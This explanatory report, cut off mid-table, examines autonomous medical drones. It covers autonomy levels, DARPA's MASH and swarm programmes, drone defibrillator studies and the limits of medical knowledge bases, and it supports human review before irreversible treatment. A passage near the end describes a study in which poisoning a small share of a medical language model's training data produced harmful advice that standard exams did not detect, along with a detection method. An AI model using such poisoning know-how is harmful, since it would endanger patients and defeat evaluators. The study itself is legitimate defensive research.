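# Medical drones that treat on their own: the risks of clinical decisions without human oversight

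## What a medical drone is, and what machines already do

A medical drone is an uncrewed machine that flies, drives or crawls to a patient and can assess and treat them. Most existing machines called medical drones fly and carry supplies, such as a defibrillator, a bag of blood or an injection for a severe allergic reaction, and people at the scene give the treatment. The more ambitious idea is a drone that reaches a patient, draws on all recorded medical knowledge, chooses a treatment and gives it, with no person able to stop it in time. Autonomous treatment here means treatment that a machine chooses and gives without a person approving that case beforehand.

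No known machine does all of this. The drone in question is a composite of five parts, each of which exists somewhere in some form:

- Knowledge: medicine in a form that a machine can use, such as written rules, a searchable library or a trained AI model.
- Patient facts: the pulse, the heart tracing, the medicines the patient already takes, where it hurts. In a prize contest that eWeek's *Inside DARPA’s High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots* describes, teams already send robots to find and assess casualties.
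- Choice: the step from those facts to a treatment, or to none.
- Delivery: the needle, pump or electrode that puts the treatment into the body. Insulin pumps that adjust their own dose do this every day.
- The human check: a person who can approve, correct or halt what the machine does.

A fault in any of these five parts can kill a patient. A loose electrode can lead a drone to treat the wrong disease even if its medical knowledge is flawless. If its dosing rule is outdated, it can give the wrong amount of the right drug despite perfect readings. The human check is meant to catch faults in the other four parts, so removing it makes each of those faults more dangerous.

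### The chest-pain case

Suppose a man alone on a remote farm has crushing chest pain, and a drone reaches him carrying a clot-dissolving drug. The drone has no radio link, so no doctor can see him, speak to him or overrule the machine.

If he is having a heart attack, a clot is blocking an artery that feeds his heart muscle, and the drug can dissolve the clot and save his life. But the same pain can come from a tear in the inner wall of the aorta, the body's largest artery, that lets blood force its way between the vessel's layers. Clotting is then one of the few things limiting the bleeding, and the drug can kill him by preventing clots from holding.

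The two conditions can look alike from the outside, and the injection cannot be taken back. But a man with a blocked artery may die if the machine withholds it. It is possible to calculate how probable a heart attack must be before injecting is the better choice, but that does not settle whether a machine should have the authority to decide.

### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a scale for that authority. It runs from A0 to A4, and the level depends mainly on who may carry out an action and whether a person must authorise it for the particular patient. The table's hypothetical examples apply the scale to the man on the farm.

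| Level | Liu and Liu's term | What the chest-pain drone would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | It displays general information on the causes of chest pain. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It reads the heart tracing and advises a remote doctor that a heart attack is likely. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the dose and waits until the doctor has looked at this man's data and released the injection. |
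| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It injects without asking, provided the readings fall within limits that doctors set in advance. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It injects, goes on measuring for hours, and changes drugs and doses as the man responds. |

A level applies to one task and one action in one setting, so one machine can operate at several levels at once. The same drone might hand out aspirin at A3 and handle the clot-dissolving drug at A2.

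Liu and Liu name two of the steps. Between A1 and A2, the machine starts to prepare actions that are ready to run, but a person must still give explicit and informed approval for each case. Between A2 and A3, that approval disappears. They call this second step the delegation boundary. It matters mainly because a doctor looking at the patient can still catch a wrong choice at A2, whereas at A3 the machine carries it out without that check. Doctors may have approved the rules months earlier, but none of them had heard of the man on the farm or knew that his pain was moving into his back.

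A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, also distinguishes drafting an order for a clinician to approve from placing the order autonomously, treating them as different levels of agency. It concludes that human oversight does the most good when it comes before an irreversible action. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, also from 2026, describes the clinical AI now in use as still substantially human-supervised. Exceptions and near-exceptions include the insulin pumps and a set of trials in Utah that reduce physicians' review of prescribing software in stages.

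The delegation boundary becomes a practical problem when the radio link is missing. An A2 drone that cannot reach its doctor cannot inject, while an A3 drone carries on without the doctor. Whoever set the level, long before the flight, has in effect already decided which of these the man will get. Liu and Liu want controls that withhold, downgrade or suspend an action when the conditions for it fail, and a lost link seems a natural trigger for such a rule. The rule would save a patient with a torn aorta by stopping the injection, but it may be fatal for a patient with a blocked coronary artery.

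Their scale cannot settle that conflict, and they don't claim it can. They offer a classification with worked examples, and they state that the examples do not establish whether delegated action is safe. They also treat more autonomy as optional, since A1 or A2 may be the right level to stay at for some tasks.

### What real medical drones do

The drones now in service are modest against that scale. HealthDay's *Drones Could Soon Fly Blood, Defibrillators And Medicine To Patients* (2026) describes their use in the United States as of November 2026. Archer First Response Systems has flown emergency drones in two Florida counties since May 2024 and has answered 15 calls. Its kits can include a defibrillator, tourniquets, Narcan for opioid overdoses, albuterol for asthma attacks and epinephrine for severe allergic reactions. Hillsborough County, also in Florida, plans to let paramedics order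 whole blood through a phone app, with a target of 3.5 minutes from order to arrival. Drones already make routine deliveries of blood, medicines and vaccines in some regions of sub-Saharan Africa where the roads are bad.

Researchers have studied the automated external defibrillator far more closely than any other medical drone cargo. This portable device reads the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock if one can help. Researchers have focused on it because speed matters in cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association estimates that the odds of survival fall by 7% to 10% with each minute without a shock.

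Whether a drone saves any of those minutes depends heavily on where it flies, because it has little time to gain in a city with plenty of ambulances. In *Drone delivery of automated external defibrillators compared with ambulance arrival*, Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues (2023) tracked real emergency calls in western Sweden. A later review, *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*, reports that the drone arrived before the ambulance in 67% of their 55 suspected cardiac arrests, with a median lead of 3 minutes and 14 seconds. The same review covers a 2025 field study by Jakobsen and colleagues in the Danish city of Aalborg. Drones there delivered the defibrillator in all 16 eligible cases and harmed nobody, but they took a median of 4 minutes 47 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 25 seconds for the ambulance.

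Drones should save more time in rural areas than in cities. The usual estimates are that they would arrive first in 93% of rural cases and save 19 minutes on average, compared with 32% and a minute and a half in the city. *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care* shows that these figures deserve some caution, because they come from a computer model of 3,165 past cardiac arrests in Stockholm County, supported by only a few test flights.

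Even when a drone arrives first, the defibrillator it carries often goes unused. The best evidence for this is a second Swedish study, *Dispatcher referral of bystanders to retrieve drone-delivered automated external defibrillators* (Schierbeck, Nord and colleagues, 2026), which examined 123 deliveries between 2020 and 2023 in which the drone arrived before the ambulance. In 62 of them, a bystander gave cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In 30 of those 62, the dispatcher told the caller to fetch the device, in 26 somebody attached it to the patient, and in 4 the patient received a shock.

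Some of that shrinkage is appropriate, because a defibrillator will not shock a heart whose rhythm a shock cannot correct. Much of the rest occurred because callers were often alone with the patient and could not leave the chest compressions, while others were distraught, unwilling or cut off. After the dispatch centre introduced a training package in June 2022, the share of resuscitated patients who had the device attached rose from 27% to 50%. That before-and-after comparison had no control group, and press coverage was also making the project better known, so the training may not explain the whole increase.

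The other 61 of the 123 deliveries matter more for autonomous treatment. Nobody started CPR in these cases because the patient showed signs of life, was apparently already dead, or had bystanders who were reluctant to act. Dispatchers have only a few sentences from a frightened caller to go on, and they rightly send help more often than it is needed. A drone that only delivers equipment does no harm if the patient has merely fainted, but one that gives injections would first have to detect that this was not the kind of emergency it was sent to treat.

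*The use of drone-delivered Automated External Defibrillators in the emergency response* describes British simulations of 11 emergencies, each with a single bystander. A drone delivered a defibrillator in nine of them. The median time from the call to take-off was 2 minutes 18 seconds. After the drone arrived overhead, another 4 minutes 35 seconds passed before the first shock, including only 16 seconds to pick up the device. A machine that could attach its own electrodes is attractive because it might shorten this second delay.

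For now, people fill all these gaps. In an American trial described in HealthDay's *Could Drone-Delivered Defibrillators Save Lives?* (2026), a pilot controls the flight, the drone lowers the defibrillator from about 100 feet, and a 911 dispatcher talks the caller through using it. In western Sweden the drones also send live video to the dispatchers. Tech.eu's *Everdrone helps save another life with drone-delivered defibrillator in Sweden* (2026) describes a successful rescue there in September 2026. A man collapsed at home, his wife called for help, and an ambulance and a drone set out. Two neighbours saw the drone, recognised its ambulance colours and went to the house. One fetched the defibrillator while the other helped with CPR. The man went home after nearly three weeks in hospital.

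That account comes from the drone's operator, the Swedish company Everdrone, whose chief executive speaks of several publicly documented rescues. *Deployment, dispatch, and delivery* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searched the research literature up to March 2026 and found 18 studies, only four of them from real emergencies, and one documented survivor. Both counts can be right, since a rescue may be reported in newspapers but not in a journal. Neither count shows how many of the survivors would have died without the drone.

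One component of these systems, the defibrillator, does make a treatment decision. It analyzes the heart rhythm and permits or refuses the shock without a clinician's approval. In one of the Florida cases, a woman had the pads on her husband's chest about four minutes before the ambulance crew arrived. The device found a rhythm that a shock could not fix, and he died. This is arguably a narrow kind of delegated action, and the public accepts it with little objection. But the conditions are unusually favorable. The device has one signal to read and one treatment to offer, and a patient whose heart has stopped has far less to lose than the man on the farm, who is awake and talking.

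### MASH: a robot that decides and a medic who assists

One public programme aims to give a machine the whole clinical decision. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US military, published the programme's call for proposals in September 2025 as *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (2025).

It targets non-compressible torso hemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the trunk that direct pressure or a tourniquet can't stop. DARPA estimates that 24% of battlefield deaths in recent conflicts were potentially survivable and that this kind of bleeding contributed to 60% of those, or about one in seven of all battlefield deaths. Current battlefield ultrasound can show blood in the torso but not where it comes from. Finding the source takes advanced imaging or exploratory surgery, and neither is available at a frontline aid post.

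The programme runs for 36 months on a budget of about $32.4 million. Phase I lasts 24 months. Teams spend the first year on detecting a bleed from sensor signals, and the second on locating its source and steering surgical tools towards it. In Phase II, which lasts 12 months, the robot must carry out the full sequence in large animals and keep the bleeding under control for 48 hours, long enough to move a casualty to a hospital.

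*Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH)* (Willis, 2025), a set of slides by the programme's manager, gives the targets the system must meet. When it reports that there is a bleed, or that there is none, it must be right more than 90% of the time in Phase I and more than 95% in Phase II for each type of report. In Phase II it must also stop the bleeding within an hour. These are demanding targets for an injury that surgeons find difficult. But a system that only just met the Phase II accuracy target would still be wrong in nearly one in twenty of its reports of a bleed, and each of those errors could mean an operation for a bleed that does not exist.

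DARPA asked for a MASH robot that works with a medic present throughout, not one that treats soldiers alone. Before the robot starts, somebody has already examined the casualty and suspected internal bleeding, and DARPA tells the teams to assume that the way into the blood vessel or abdomen is open. The medic then positions the robot, changes its tools, moves external scanners over the body, and gives blood and fluids.

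DARPA requires the system, not the medic, to locate the bleed, choose the treatment and decide whether to treat at all. Its *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) states that the medic should make no decisions about steering the robot through a vessel or about the procedure that stops the bleeding, though the machine may guide the medic through manual tasks. Willis also rules out any proposal that falls short of "full (Level 5) surgical autonomy", a grade from a separate scale for surgical robots. A working MASH system would rank at A3 or above on Liu and Liu's gradient, even with a trained person standing next to the patient.

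The programme covers the abdomen and pelvis but not the chest, and it excludes research on human subjects. It also excludes injuries that would kill within 30 minutes, because the robot could not act in time. The teams only have to build a machine that works in a laboratory, and the portable version for the field will exist only as a design.

### The request for casualty robots

A separate DARPA request is easy to confuse with MASH. The agency published the request on 13 April 2026 and stopped accepting proposals on 3 June. Military Times' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (26 May 2026) brought it to a wider public. The article places the request in the government's Small Business Innovation Research scheme, whereas DARPA lists it under the sister scheme, Small Business Technology Transfer.

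MASH is about one robot operating inside the body at an aid post. DARPA's later request, *Medical Swarm Robotics for Extraction and Life-Saving Interventions*, is about many small robots working on the outside of the body where the casualty fell. Two of the four tasks it lists concern moving the patient: dragging a casualty 10 metres or onto a litter, and bracing a broken limb. The other two are treatments: stopping heavy bleeding from a limb or from where it joins the trunk, and giving drugs by an injection into muscle or a needle into bone. A design must perform at least one task of each kind.

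DARPA's *Medical Swarm Robotics for Extraction and Life-Saving Interventions Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the robots would work as a swarm. Several units, ideally identical, would communicate to share a task and lock together to form a new shape, such as a splint or a tourniquet. If one unit were lost, the others would carry on. The units should be small enough to travel in a soldier's kit or on a drone. Because they could arrive by drone, this request is closer than MASH to the machine on the farm, which flies in, finds the injury and puts a needle into a person with no medic beside them.

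It is also much further from being built. DARPA has only asked for proposals. In the first six months, teams need only show that the components are feasible, which they can do in a laboratory and on manikins. The second phase ends with teams demonstrating two of the four tasks on manikins, animals or cadavers.

### Where no clinician can arrive in time

DARPA justifies its request for casualty robots by pointing to wounded people who cannot treat themselves, have no comrade nearby, or lie where human medics cannot go. The agency expects large wars to bring mass casualties and slow evacuation, and it sees civilian uses in collapsed buildings, fires and chemical accidents. Such patients would get no care without the robot, so it is fairer to compare its results with no treatment than with the work of a good surgeon. If it saves some people who would otherwise certainly have died, it would have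 to make mistakes very often to do more harm than good.

The "better than nothing" argument is strong, and it may well be sufficient for a soldier bleeding to death under rubble. It is weaker when its assumptions are less certain. One assumption is that the patient will die without treatment. That is close to true of a stopped heart, but much less true when a condition is only suspected. According to DARPA's figures, more than 10% of recent evacuations for suspected torso bleeding turned out to involve none. The man on the farm might survive an untreated heart attack until an ambulance came. If he had a torn aorta, he might reach a surgeon alive provided that nobody had given him the drug, so treatment could be worse for him than no treatment.

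The argument also assumes that nobody can help, but people say this about quite different situations. At the MASH aid post, a medic is present but lacks a surgeon's skill. In a Swedish living room, neighbours are present and a dispatcher can coach them. In both places, a machine could supply the missing knowledge and still leave a person with the power to say no, though DARPA has chosen not to design MASH that way. The choice is between autonomous treatment and no treatment only where there is neither a helper nor a working communications link. Such places exist, but a machine built for them would also work where a doctor was merely busy or expensive, and the case for letting it decide alone would not necessarily apply there.

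## What a medical database holds and what it lacks

A drone that has lost its radio link can use only the medical information stored on board. To supply it, engineers can write rules by hand, train a model on medical text, or load a library for the drone to search. Each method produces a different kind of mistake, which people have to correct in a different way.

### Three ways to encode medicine

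Hand-written rules are the oldest method. The best-known example is MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the early 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections such as meningitis and to recommend antibiotics. Its builders questioned specialists and turned the answers into several hundred rules. One of them, in plain English, runs:

> If the organism (1) loses the purple dye in a Gram stain (a standard laboratory test), (2) is rod-shaped and (3) grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

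The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and +1 (certainly true). MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it found the rules that ended in an identity, checked each rule's conditions, and prompted the doctor for any missing facts. It then multiplied the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. If the laboratory was sure of the stain and shape but only 0.7 certain about the oxygen, this rule contributed 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If another rule supported the same organism at 0.5, MYCIN added half of the remaining distance to 1, for a total of 0.42 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.71.

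That arithmetic treats the two rules as independent evidence, so 0.71 is too high if both depend on the same smudged slide. The main advantage of rules is that people can read them. An expert who disagrees with a rule can rewrite it, and after a death an investigator can find the exact rule that led the machine to give the drug. But a rule-based machine cannot handle a case nobody foresaw, and somebody has to write and maintain every rule.

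Training a model avoids that labour. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text, and it stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model can complete a sentence about treating meningitis, although it contains no stored line about meningitis.

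*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) describes how Google built Med-PaLM by adapting a version of PaLM, a general model with 540 billion weights, that had been tuned to follow instructions. Med-PaLM was the first model to pass a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, scoring 67.2%. Five months later, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) reported a score of 86.5% for its successor, Med-PaLM 2, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*. Physicians who compared answers to 1,066 consumer questions preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to other physicians' on eight of nine measures. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) covers other models from this period, including ClinicalGPT, whose makers added medical records and multi-turn consultations to the training text.

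Later models have far exceeded these scores, which also measured something fairly narrow. An exam question needs an answer that examiners agree on, so a high score mostly shows that a model has learned settled medical knowledge. The Med-PaLM team itself concluded that many limitations had to be overcome before clinical use.

Nobody can correct a trained model by editing one line. Its makers have to train it further, which may introduce new errors, or wait for the next version. Its typical errors are also harder to spot than a missing rule. It can produce a false dose as fluently as a correct one. It can also favour whatever its training text repeated most often, so it may recommend a drug that a thousand old articles supported even though one new trial showed that the drug kills.

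Retrieval is meant to fix this by having the machine look up documents when a question comes in and base its answer on them. In a common design, software cuts the library into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The library is easy to update, because a librarian can replace a withdrawn guideline and the machine will use the new one by the next morning.

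The search can still pick the wrong passage. It may rank a general passage on chest pain above the paragraph about a torn aorta that would have changed the decision. Even when the search finds the correct passage, the model can misread it or rely on what it learned in training instead. A drone out of radio contact can search only its onboard copy of the database, which lacks any changes made since its last update.

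### How much of medicine rests on strong trials

A perfect copy of the medical literature would include many claims that medicine hasn't established. This is visible in clinical guidelines, the documents in which specialist societies tell doctors what to do, because many of them grade their own evidence. The best grade generally requires randomised trials, which assign patients to a treatment or a comparison by chance so that the groups should differ only in the treatment.

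Cardiology is one of the fields of medicine most studied in clinical trials. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, counted the grades of 6,329 recommendations in the main American and European heart guidelines. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, did the same for 76 guidelines published between 2013 and 2024.

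| Guidelines | Level A: several randomised trials, or one large one | Level B: one randomised trial, or observational studies | Level C: expert opinion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (Fanaroff and colleagues) | 8.5% | 50.0% | 41.5% |
| European (Fanaroff and colleagues) | 14.2% | 31.0% | 54.8% |
| Both, 2013–2024 (Gomes and colleagues) | 14.1% | about 40% | 46.0% |

Level B recommendations often lack randomised evidence. American guidelines began in 2015 to separate those that had randomised data from those that did not, and only 26.5% had any. Firm wording does not reliably indicate strong evidence either, since only 12.9% of the American recommendations worded as plain instructions to do something or not to do it reached level A.

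Fanaroff and colleagues compared American and European guidelines with their earlier editions and found no meaningful increase in the share of level A recommendations, even as trials accumulated. The number of such recommendations per guideline had not risen much either. This weakens one explanation they considered, that a good trial settles one question but opens several new ones, so the percentage can fall while knowledge grows. In the 2024 guidelines that Gomes and colleagues examined, 16.2% of recommendations had solid randomised evidence.

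A recommendation with a low evidence grade can still be right. A heart whose rhythm is too chaotic to pump blood should get a shock, and no randomised trial is needed to show that. Large trials support the clot-dissolving drug on the farm drone, at least for patients who really are having a heart attack. But if a machine stores only the recommendation "give drug X", it loses the distinction between a treatment tested on thousands of patients and one that a committee thought sensible. A machine acting alone needs that distinction, since it might reasonably act on level A recommendations and hold back on level C ones.

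Storing the grade helps, but heart societies grade evidence differently. *Heart Failure Management in 2023* compares their schemes. One good trial backed by a high-quality patient registry can earn an A in the American scheme, while the European scheme gives a single trial a B. Software that merged the two libraries without translating the grades would rank the same evidence differently depending on which document it found.

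Keeping the library current is another weakness. Gomes and colleagues scored how rigorously the societies had developed their guidelines, and the average was 29 out of 56. Having a procedure for updating the guideline was among the lowest-scoring items. A retrieval system can replace an outdated guideline within hours, but only after the society recognizes that it is outdated.

### When trials overturn accepted practice

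A medical reversal occurs when a randomised trial shows that an established practice is no better than what came before it, or than doing less. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) examined 3,017 trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals, or 13%.

That percentage understates how often established practices failed, because 1,373 of the trials tested new treatments, which by definition cannot be reversals. Of the other 1,644 trials, 396 (24%) went against established practice. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* examined trials in cancer journals and found 64 reversals, which were 4% of all the trials but 13% of the 495 that tested established practice.

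Researchers tend to run trials on practices they already doubt, and editors of famous journals like surprising results, so the 396 reversals don't show that a quarter of medicine is wrong. Systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, confirmed only 53% of them; the rest had inconclusive reviews or none. Many of the overturned practices were useless rather than dangerous.

Some did do harm, including one close to this report's subject, a machine that performs chest compressions. Rescuers' compressions get shallower and slower as they tire, so a machine that keeps a steady depth and rate seemed an obvious improvement, and the US Food and Drug Administration cleared one in 2002. In a trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues include, 5.8% of the patients who got the machine left hospital alive, compared with 9.9% of those who got manual compressions. That difference could be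 chance, but the difference in brain function is harder to dismiss: 3.1% of the machine group left hospital with good function, compared with 7.5% of the manual group. A database from 2005 would have contained the engineering argument and the clearance, but neither would have revealed the risk.

### CAST: drugs that worked on the tracing and killed the patient

The best-known reversal concerns heart attack survivors. Many have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives.

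The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that inference with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave 2,309 patients one of the drugs and monitored their heart tracings. The drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to continue the drug or take a placebo.

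The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. The final figures, which the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* summarises, cover an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from a disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
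| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference of 4.8 percentage points means one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. The investigators could not explain the mechanism, though the drugs can probably provoke the rhythm disturbances they are meant to prevent. The trial continued with moricizine alone, and *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) covers that second phase, which also ended early because of excess deaths.

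At the start of 1989, a perfect database would have held the link between extra beats and sudden death, good evidence that the drugs removed the extra beats, and a record of current practice. In a survey of American cardiologists from that period, about half of the 252 who replied gave antiarrhythmic drugs to patients like those in CAST. Their most common first choice for rhythm problems, though, was a beta blocker, a different class of drug that trials had shown to reduce deaths. Software that learned from textbooks and prescriptions would probably have recommended suppressing the extra beats.

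Software that graded its evidence should have reported that nobody knew whether suppressing arrhythmias saved lives. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an official summary, lists this as the question the trial was to settle.

Software that pooled every published trial might have gone further. A 1988 review of 14 trials, mainly of lidocaine, an older drug for the same purpose, found that the odds of early death were about a third higher on the drug. The result fell just short of statistical significance, with a plausible range from 2% lower to 95% higher. Another review, in 1989, found a clear increase. Chalmers (2015) argues in *The true lorcainide story* that many people would not have died early if doctors had paid attention to these reviews. This is probably the best argument for a machine that reads everything. Still, the reviews mostly concerned a different drug, given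 in hospital in the first days, so they gave doctors reason to suspect encainide and flecainide but did not prove them harmful.

A more relevant trial was not published until 1993, so no database could have contained it before then. In that trial, run in 1980, the British cardiologist John Hampton and his colleagues tested lorcainide, which belongs to the same drug class as encainide and flecainide, in 95 heart-attack patients. Nine of the 48 on the drug died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. According to Hampton's 2015 account for the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of fair tests of treatments, the team had set out to measure heart rhythms, not deaths, and put the difference down to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and everybody forgot about the trial.

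Gaps like this are systematic. *Publication bias* (1993) pooled four projects that had followed 997 studies from the start, and found that studies with significant results were more likely to be published. A machine trained on the published record therefore starts out overestimating how well treatments work, and training it on more of the same record does not correct the error.

Magnesium is another example of this weakness, but here pooling the trials was misleading. Seven small trials suggested that magnesium saved lives after a heart attack, and in 1993 an analysis that pooled the available trials called it "effective, safe, simple and inexpensive". A very large trial then found no benefit, as the editorial *Misleading meta-analysis* recounts. Pooling trials would have given a useful warning about lidocaine, but a few years later it would have led to every drone being stocked with magnesium.

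CAST also shows the risk of letting a machine check its own work. If a drone in 1988 had treated the extra beats and read the tracing again, it would have found the tracing clean. By every measurement available to it, the treatment would have succeeded. It could have built up an excellent record over thousands of patients, because the outcome that mattered came months later and its sensors could not detect it.

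After CAST, American regulators narrowed the drugs' approved uses but still allowed them for immediately life-threatening rhythm disturbances, because CAST had not studied patients with those conditions. The correct database update was therefore to restrict flecainide's listed uses, and deleting the drug would have been a mistake.

### Sound rules that conflict

A database that contains only good recommendations can still produce bad advice, because each guideline usually covers one disease and patients often have several. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) applied every recommendation from the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions: high blood pressure, diabetes, osteoporosis, arthritis and chronic lung disease.

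She ended up with 12 medicines, in 19 doses spread over five times of day, which cost her $406 a month, and she had to follow a demanding programme of diet, exercise and self-monitoring. The treatments also interfered with each other. Common anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis can raise blood pressure, and some blood-pressure tablets raise blood sugar, which her diabetes treatment is meant to lower. Most of the guidelines that the team examined gave little or no advice on older patients with several diseases.

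Better evidence for each rule would not solve this. The trials behind the blood-pressure tablet and the diabetes drug may both be flawless, but neither shows what happens when a frail woman takes both with ten other medicines. Twelve medicines make 66 possible pairs, and researchers have tested few of these in trials, let alone whole combinations. Somebody has to decide what matters most for her. A doctor might, ideally after asking her, stop the drug that protects her in ten years' time so that she stays steady on her feet now.

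A drone on an emergency call has the same problem, with less time to resolve it. Suppose the man on the farm takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat. The guideline for his heartbeat recommends the thinner, the guideline for heart attacks recommends a clot-dissolving drug, and taking both drugs raises his risk of bleeding into the brain. A MYCIN-style system would need another rule for the combination. A retrieval system might find only one of the two guidelines. A language model might well detect the conflict, but it would still have to weigh two risks that few trials have measured together.

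### Missing patients and unwritten skill

The people in trials are often unlike the people who need treatment. Hampton's lorcainide trial excluded patients who had heart failure, had low blood pressure on admission or were already taking a beta blocker, which removed many of the sickest. By the 1990s he had begun to lose faith in trials, partly because his own patients always seemed older than those in the published studies and had more diseases. The gap is also geographic, since 92% of the trials behind the 396 reversals took place in high-income countries.

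A treatment that works in the people studied does not always work in others. Guidelines recommended the antidepressant mirtazapine for depression at any age, and doctors commonly gave it or sertraline to older patients. When researchers later tested both drugs in 326 people with Alzheimer's disease and depression, neither was better than placebo. A database that correctly listed both as proven antidepressants would still have led to the wrong advice for this group.

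Some medical knowledge is never written down. MYCIN's builders found early on that getting knowledge from experts was harder than writing the software, a problem their successors called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient "looks wrong" before any reading changes, and may be unable to say what she saw. A surgeon knows by feel how much force a tissue will take. Language models have eased part of the problem because they learn from millions of examples that nobody had to turn into rules. But they can learn only from what somebody recorded, and much of bedside medicine leaves no record beyond a line such as "patient appears unwell".

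### Retracted papers and corrupted sources

When a journal retracts a paper for serious errors or fraud, copies remain online, other articles go on citing it, and a guideline may rely on it for years. Somebody has to trace which rules in a rule-based machine came from the paper. A librarian can delete it from a searchable library, but can't remove its influence on the reviews that relied on it. A trained model doesn't store the paper as a separate entry, so nobody can delete it that way.

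In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 prominent papers, 30 times each. All the papers had been retracted or had raised serious concerns. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and most of the papers got high marks. When the team asked whether 61 claims from retracted papers were true, the model agreed about two-thirds of the time. This was a small model from 2024. A current system that searches the web could find a retraction notice, but an offline drone could find it only if somebody had put the notice in its library.

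People can also corrupt sources deliberately. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced a very small share of a training set with false medical statements. The resulting models gave harmful advice more often, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests, so an exam score like Med-PaLM's would not have exposed the damage. Software that compared the models' statements with a curated map of medical facts caught about 92% of the harmful passages. A drone could carry such software, but the map also needs protection and updates, and it includes any errors that medicine accepted as fact when the map was made.

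### Doctors have the same gaps

Doctors also rely on this weak evidence and treat the patients whom trials left out, and they have read only a tiny fraction of what a machine can store. No cardiologist knows all 6,329 recommendations in the heart guidelines, let alone the trials behind them.

As far as stored knowledge goes, the reply is largely right. Doctors believed and acted on the theory that CAST disproved. Chalmers notes that they kept using antiarrhythmic drugs after the reviews had pointed to harm, so a machine that weighed those reviews properly might have done better than most of the profession. Machines could also be corrected faster, since a whole fleet of drones could switch overnight. Avanzini found that Italian doctors halved their use of antiarrhythmic drugs after heart attacks, a success for evidence, but the fall ran from the early 1980s to the early 1990s.

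The reply is weaker on how errors spread. Disagreement among doctors limits the damage from any one mistake. If doctors had prescribed encainide or flecainide to half of 1,000 patients like those in CAST, there would have been about 24 extra deaths in ten months, based on the trial's figures. Identical drones with the same database would have given the drugs to all 1,000 and caused about 48. A doctor with doubts can also wait, or call a colleague, before doing something irreversible. Designers can give a drone a rule to hold back when the evidence is thin, but they have to write that rule in advance and accept that some patients will die because of it.

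The overnight correction also depends on someone noticing the error. Disagreement among doctors helps with that too, because it leaves some patients untreated for comparison. Hampton's team was not alarmed by ten deaths among its 95 patients, because it expected about one in ten to die after a heart attack. An operator whose drones gave flecainide to everyone might also have found nothing odd if 8% of the patients died within ten months. The CAST investigators could see the harm only because 743 people had taken a placebo.

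## Getting the facts about the patient

Medical knowledge consists mostly of conditional statements. The recommendation behind the farm drone's drug is roughly to give it if a blocked artery is causing a heart attack, no hospital can open the artery soon enough, and the patient has none of the conditions that make bleeding especially dangerous. A drone can store that recommendation and still have no basis for injecting the drug, because each condition concerns the man on the ground and the database contains nothing about him.

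Doctors get the facts they need for a clinical decision by asking the patient questions (the history), examining the body, taking measurements and reading old records. A machine needs the same four sources, and each can fail in several ways.

| Source | The fact is missing | The fact is false | The fact is true but misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | The man is too breathless to describe how the pain began. | He denies taking a blood thinner because he knows it only as his "heart tablet". | He says the pain "came on this morning", and the software records a gradual start. |
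| Examination | Nothing on the drone can feel the pulse in both wrists. | A thick coat hides the movement of his chest, so the camera undercounts his breaths. | The software takes skin that is pale from cold as a sign of blood loss. |
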